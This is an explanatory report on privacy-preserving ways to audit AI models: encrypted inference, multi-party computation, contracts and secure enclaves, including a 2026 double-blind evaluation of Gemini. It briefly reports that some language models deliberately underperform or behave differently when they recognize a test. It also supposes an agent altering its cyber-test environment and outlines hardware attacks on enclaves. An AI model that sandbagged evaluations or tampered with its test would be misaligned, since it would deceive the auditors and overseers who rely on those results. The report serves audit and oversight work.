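Multiple-choice questions for a language model are also a fixed test, and encrypted models with up to 8 billion weights can answer them fast enough. Conversations are much slower. At the best published speed for Llama 2 7B, a reply of 200 tokens takes about three and a half minutes, so 20 exchanges take more than an hour. An auditor trying to provoke harmful behaviour might need hundreds of such conversations. The system that reached this speed is also limited to 128 encrypted tokens, which most conversations would soon exceed.

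Agents are even harder to audit with encrypted inference. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a web browser and reading what they return. The company can't read the encrypted output, so it can't tell when the model is calling a tool. The auditor would have to decrypt each call, run the tool and encrypt the result, so the audit would test the model with the auditor's tools instead of the company's.

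Fan and colleagues measured 2.9 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one GPU. At that rate, an agent that takes 50 steps and reads 2,000 tokens at each would spend more than three days on reading alone for a single task. Their runs covered only 128 tokens, and the time per token would probably be longer for a text of 100,000 tokens.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took part in a joint exercise on testing agents that focused on methods rather than scores. Earlier exercises had found that small changes in method can have a large effect on results. Replacing a model's activation functions with polynomials, or an agent's tools with substitutes, is a change of this kind.

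### Activations and gradients

Some audits examine a model's hidden layers. In their third experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognize when four language models, with 24 to 72 billion weights, were lying. They opened the layers to the detectors one at a time, starting from the output, and found that only the first hidden layer they opened was crucial.

The company could send encrypted activations for the auditor to decrypt, but these values expose the model's weights, as they do in client-aided inference. Running the lie detector under encryption would be safer. A simple detector is a weighted sum of a layer's activations. The auditor could encrypt the detector's weights, and the company would multiply them by the encrypted activations and return only the encrypted sum. For a layer of 4,096 values, this takes one multiplication of ciphertexts and twelve rotations, which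 is very little computation compared with running the model.

The company would still have to limit the number of detectors. A detector with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else reads out a single activation, so 4,096 of them would reveal the whole layer.

Gradients, which measure how an output changes when the input changes slightly, can also leak weights. In the toy network with the input (2, 1), ReLU switches the first unit off, so the logit for "see a doctor" depends only on the second unit. The logit's gradient is 1.5 × (0.5, 1) = (0.75, 1.5), a multiple of the second unit's weights. Computing a gradient means going back through all the layers, so it would take at least twice as long as computing an answer. The company would also need a polynomial to approximate the slope of ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and is harder to approximate than ReLU itself.

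### Filters, instructions and models that recognize a test

A deployed chatbot's hidden instructions are easy to include in an encrypted run, because the company knows them and can process them unencrypted.

Filters that block dangerous questions or answers are harder to audit under encryption. A filter is usually another network, so it would have to run under encryption as well. The company couldn't see the filter's output, so it would have to multiply the answer's logits by an encrypted 0 or 1, and producing that value requires a comparison. A filter that checks the whole answer before it is released wouldn't work, because the auditor has to decrypt each token before the model can generate the next. The auditor could instead test the model under encryption and test the filters separately through the ordinary product, using questions it is willing to reveal.

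Encryption also doesn't stop a model from responding differently to test inputs than to ordinary ones, because the encrypted network computes nearly the same function as the original. Suppose the auditor's photographs come from a clinic that puts a ruler beside every mole, and the classifier has learned to flag moles more readily when a ruler is present. The encrypted classifier will do the same, and the auditor will measure a lower miss rate than customers get with photographs that have no ruler.

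Language models have more ways to recognize a test, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) notes that some deliberately underperform during evaluations. Neither encrypted inference nor secure hardware solves this problem, so the auditor needs test questions that look like ordinary use.

Some audits assess a company's internal safeguards as well as its model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that it is hard to judge whether these safeguards are sufficient because most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. Encrypted inference lets evaluators run a model on secret questions, but it can't replace that access.

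### Access under contract and multi-party computation

The simplest alternative is ordinary API access with a contract that forbids the company from logging the questions. It works with a model of any size, and the auditor can test the whole product, hold long conversations and let agents use the company's real tools. But the auditor has to trust the company to keep the test secret and run the right model.

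People who worked on the same Google pilot describe this risk differently. Isaac and colleagues write that contracts and zero-logging have long kept outside prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues warn that prompts could still leak into training data by accident. A contract therefore works best for questions the auditor can replace after use.

Contracts also leave room for dispute about how much the auditor may see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

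Multi-party computation hides the test without requiring trust in the company or a chip maker. The hybrid protocols described earlier are a good choice for a small image classifier when CKKS's polynomial approximations would change too many labels, provided both sides can stay online and handle the heavy network traffic.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave decrypts the data only inside protected hardware, an approach the industry calls confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) supports this approach on the grounds that homomorphic encryption had "not yet matured enough" for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. The paper puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Published CKKS runs have since reached models with 8 billion parameters, so the objection still applies to the largest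 models, but not to the mole classifier.

In the mole audit, an enclave would work like this:

1. One of the parties starts the enclave, usually on a cloud provider's machine. The chip creates a fresh key and encrypts everything that the enclave keeps in memory.
2. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. This signed report is called an attestation.
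3. The company and the auditor each check that the manufacturer vouches for the chip and that the hashes match the program they agreed on. They include a fresh random number in the request, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The company sends its weights and the auditor sends its photographs, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
5. The enclave runs the ordinary network, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

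With secure hardware, nobody has to replace ReLU or choose intervals for polynomial approximations. If the attested program also hashes the weights, the auditor can compare that hash with the company's commitment. This check takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that newer enclaves can protect a whole virtual machine, so developers no longer have to write special software for them.

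A hash is useful only if the auditor knows what the hashed program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a general-purpose program that contains no secrets and that every party can inspect. Its build should also be reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the source code gets an identical file. A party with sole control of the build could add a function that copies out the photographs or the weights.

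However, the company may want to hide some of the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues propose letting it black out those lines while software checks that they call only approved functions. These could include addition and matrix multiplication, because neither can send data out of the enclave. The auditor would then know that the hidden code can't leak the test, without learning how the network is built.

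### The double-blind evaluation of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. AVERI, a non-profit AI auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each ran an evaluation.

AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

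The model ran on one Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud, on a machine whose processor encrypted its memory with Intel TDX. PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, managed the exchange. Each side could first upload a mock version of its model or test so that the other could write compatible code. Each then uploaded the real material and reviewed the code, which could run only after both had approved it. The only extra power of the side hosting the enclave was to switch it off.

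According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google didn't see the responses either. AVERI staff decrypted and graded them themselves. The auditor therefore saw individual answers, as it would with CKKS, but as text, without a logit for every possible token.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia's earlier measurements, not the pilot. They found that the main burden was legal agreements and code review. As MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes, nobody published a score for Gemini. The pilot is evidence that organizations will entrust real secrets to an enclave, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe Gemini is.

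The protection was also weaker than the design allows, for three reasons that Trask and colleagues acknowledge:

- Gemini depended on proprietary code that Google couldn't replace with open-source functions in time. AVERI couldn't inspect all of this code or check it against the approved list, but accepted the arrangement.
- Google publishes reference hashes and source code for the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because they require private signing keys.
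- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Google thus owned the model, provided the cloud and took part in the checking process. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude against them, which is less reassuring when the cloud provider is also the company under audit. Using another provider's cloud and an independent verification service would partly solve this problem, but the uninspected code would remain a weakness.

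The model also fit on one GPU, while the largest models need many. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what organizations have put in place.

### Earlier trials and larger models

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal of the same approach. Anthropic and UK AISI, then called the UK AI Safety Institute, used the old language model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio as public stand-ins for their secrets. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would want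 to hide in a real audit.

Schnabl and colleagues designed *Attestable Audits* to connect the audit to the deployed model as well. The audit enclave publishes a signed record of the score and the hashes of the model, test code and test data. When a customer later sends a question, a second enclave checks that its model has the hash in that record before answering. The customer gets a signed statement linking the answer to the audited model.

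A test of the idea ran Llama 3.1 8B in a CPU-only enclave on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table compares the enclave with the same number of CPU cores outside it and with a GPU.

| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | \$5.80 | \$2.61 | \$0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

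The enclave itself reduced the speed by only a tenth. Most of the slowdown came from running a language model without a GPU. Even so, four processor cores in an enclave produced more tokens per second than the fastest encrypted run of Llama 2 7B, which produced about one per second on eight GPUs.

Schnabl and colleagues had to round the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit them into memory, and they attribute the lower accuracy partly to this rounding. The results of an audit of the rounded model may not hold for the original, which is also a problem when auditing a network retrained for CKKS. Their protocol can prove that the rounded model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. An enclave with a GPU could run a model of this size with its original weights.

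The largest test so far also involved access to internal activations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports measurements by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1. The model has about 744 billion parameters, more than 90 times as many as Llama 3 8B, and ran on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Confidential computing made it 33.4% slower with software attached to copy out activations, and 6.7% slower without that software. In the most detailed measurement, the slowdown reached 38.3%.

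Most of the difference came from how the processor sends instructions to the GPU. Generating one token takes hundreds of instructions. Normally the GPU records the sequence once and then replays it on a single command, but the tool for copying activations doesn't run during a replay. The processor therefore had to send every instruction separately over an encrypted link. Switching off the recording, without copying any activations, slowed the detailed test by 33.1%, nearly all of the 38.3%.

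The design that Pour Demain proposes would also let an auditor change activations and compute gradients, while limiting what can leave the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which describes a similar design, says that the enclaves are ready for use but that somebody still has to build and test the layer that gives auditors these measurements. Until then, the controls meant to keep weights from leaking exist largely as a plan.

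Other measurements vary widely. Verma and Drean (2026) tested newer Blackwell GPUs in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* The delay per token grew by about 1% with software adapted to confidential computing. With unadapted software, it grew by about 30% when the GPUs were busy and by more than 100% when they had few requests. Verma and Drean, like McCann-Sayles, write for Tinfoil, which runs models in enclaves commercially, but the larger increases are unfavorable to its product. Even a doubling is far smaller than the roughly 10,000-fold slowdown of encrypted language models.

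### Reasons to distrust enclaves

An enclave's security guarantees depend on secrets stored in the chip. If those secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys that certify them, an attacker can produce a valid attestation for a machine without the enclave's protections. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) also warns that attestation can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. The auditor may know exactly which program is running without knowing that the program, or the chip's own closed software, has a flaw.

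Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in secure hardware, including some that don't rely on side channels. In one attack published in 2025, altered memory modules make two addresses refer to the same memory location, so an attacker can bypass the protection on one address by using the other. Other researchers showed that year that someone with physical access to a server could recover attestation keys by monitoring its memory traffic with fairly cheap equipment.

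Physical attacks matter more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing, because one of the parties may own the machine. A company that hosts the enclave could break it to get the auditor's test, and an auditor that hosts it could break it to get the company's weights. Connections between GPUs may also be exposed. Verma and Drean note that confidential mode leaves these connections unencrypted on the Hopper generation, which includes the H200s in the GLM-5.1 test.

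Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could run the same audit in enclaves on chips from different manufacturers and later choose which attestation to trust. That makes a false result harder to produce, but it weakens secrecy, because breaking any one enclave exposes the data.

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still makes attacks harder. ANSSI adds that confidential computing isn't enough by itself to secure an entire system.

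### When homomorphic encryption is the better choice

Kun is more sceptical of enclaves. He admits that he isn't an expert on hardware security, but says that the way colleagues who break such hardware for a living talk about it doesn't inspire confidence. His argument for homomorphic encryption is limited to uses that meet certain conditions:

- The model is small, roughly the kind that was common in 2020.
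- Privacy is critical for both sides.
- There are few users.
- The server doesn't need to see the result.
- The job can wait.

The mole audit meets the first three and the last. The fourth is less certain, because the company will want to know that the auditor reported the result honestly. Kun explains that the key holder could prove it decrypted a ciphertext correctly without revealing the key, but that such proofs are still hard to scale to CKKS. The parties could instead settle disputes with photographs set aside for that purpose.

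The table compares the four methods for an auditor who wants to keep a test secret.

| | API access under contract | Multi-party computation | CKKS | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps the test secret | The company's promise | Cryptography | Cryptography and the auditor's key | The chip, its manufacturer and the approved code |
| Slowdown | None | Large, with heavy traffic | About 10,000-fold for language models | About 1% to more than 100% on GPUs |
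| Large model tested | Any model on sale | ResNet-50 | Llama 3 8B | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters |
| Evidence of which model ran | The company's word, plus comparisons of answers | Hidden checks or added proofs | Hidden checks or added proofs | Attestation, if it covers the weights |

For a secret fixed test of a small model, CKKS is the better choice if the auditor doesn't trust the hardware or the company that hosts it. The auditor then has to check that the converted network behaves like the original and that the company hasn't substituted another model. If both sides accept the hardware, an enclave is the better choice because it is faster and runs the original network. For a frontier model, an enclave is currently the only one of the four methods that could hide a test from the company by technical means.

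Agents are awkward to audit even in an enclave, because an agent that browses the web sends data out. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of cyberattack skills safer, since a model that altered its test environment would change the hash and halt the run. But they also explain that someone with access could change the code after the chip signs the hash. Halting a run this way would therefore require repeated measurements while the agent works.

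The final table matches each audit task with a method.

| Audit task | Can CKKS do it? | Choice for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a fixed, secret test | Yes, with short answers and up to about 8 billion weights | Secure enclave |
| Error rates by group | Yes, with enough cases in every group; with a shared key if nobody may see individual results | Secure enclave |
| Alterations chosen in advance | Yes, after testing the intervals on similar inputs | Secure enclave |
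| Search for the worst alteration | Only for a small sample | Secure enclave that allows gradients |
| Long written answers | Only for small models, with days or weeks to spare | Secure enclave |
| Adaptive questioning | For image classifiers, but too slow for most conversations | Secure enclave, or a contract if the company may see the questions |
| Agents that use tools | No | API access under contract; an enclave if all the tools can run inside it |
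| Activations and gradients | Simple detectors in principle, but gradients are slow and leak weights | Secure enclave with limits on what leaves it |
| The whole product, including filters | No | API access under contract |
| The company's internal safeguards | No | Assessment inside the company |
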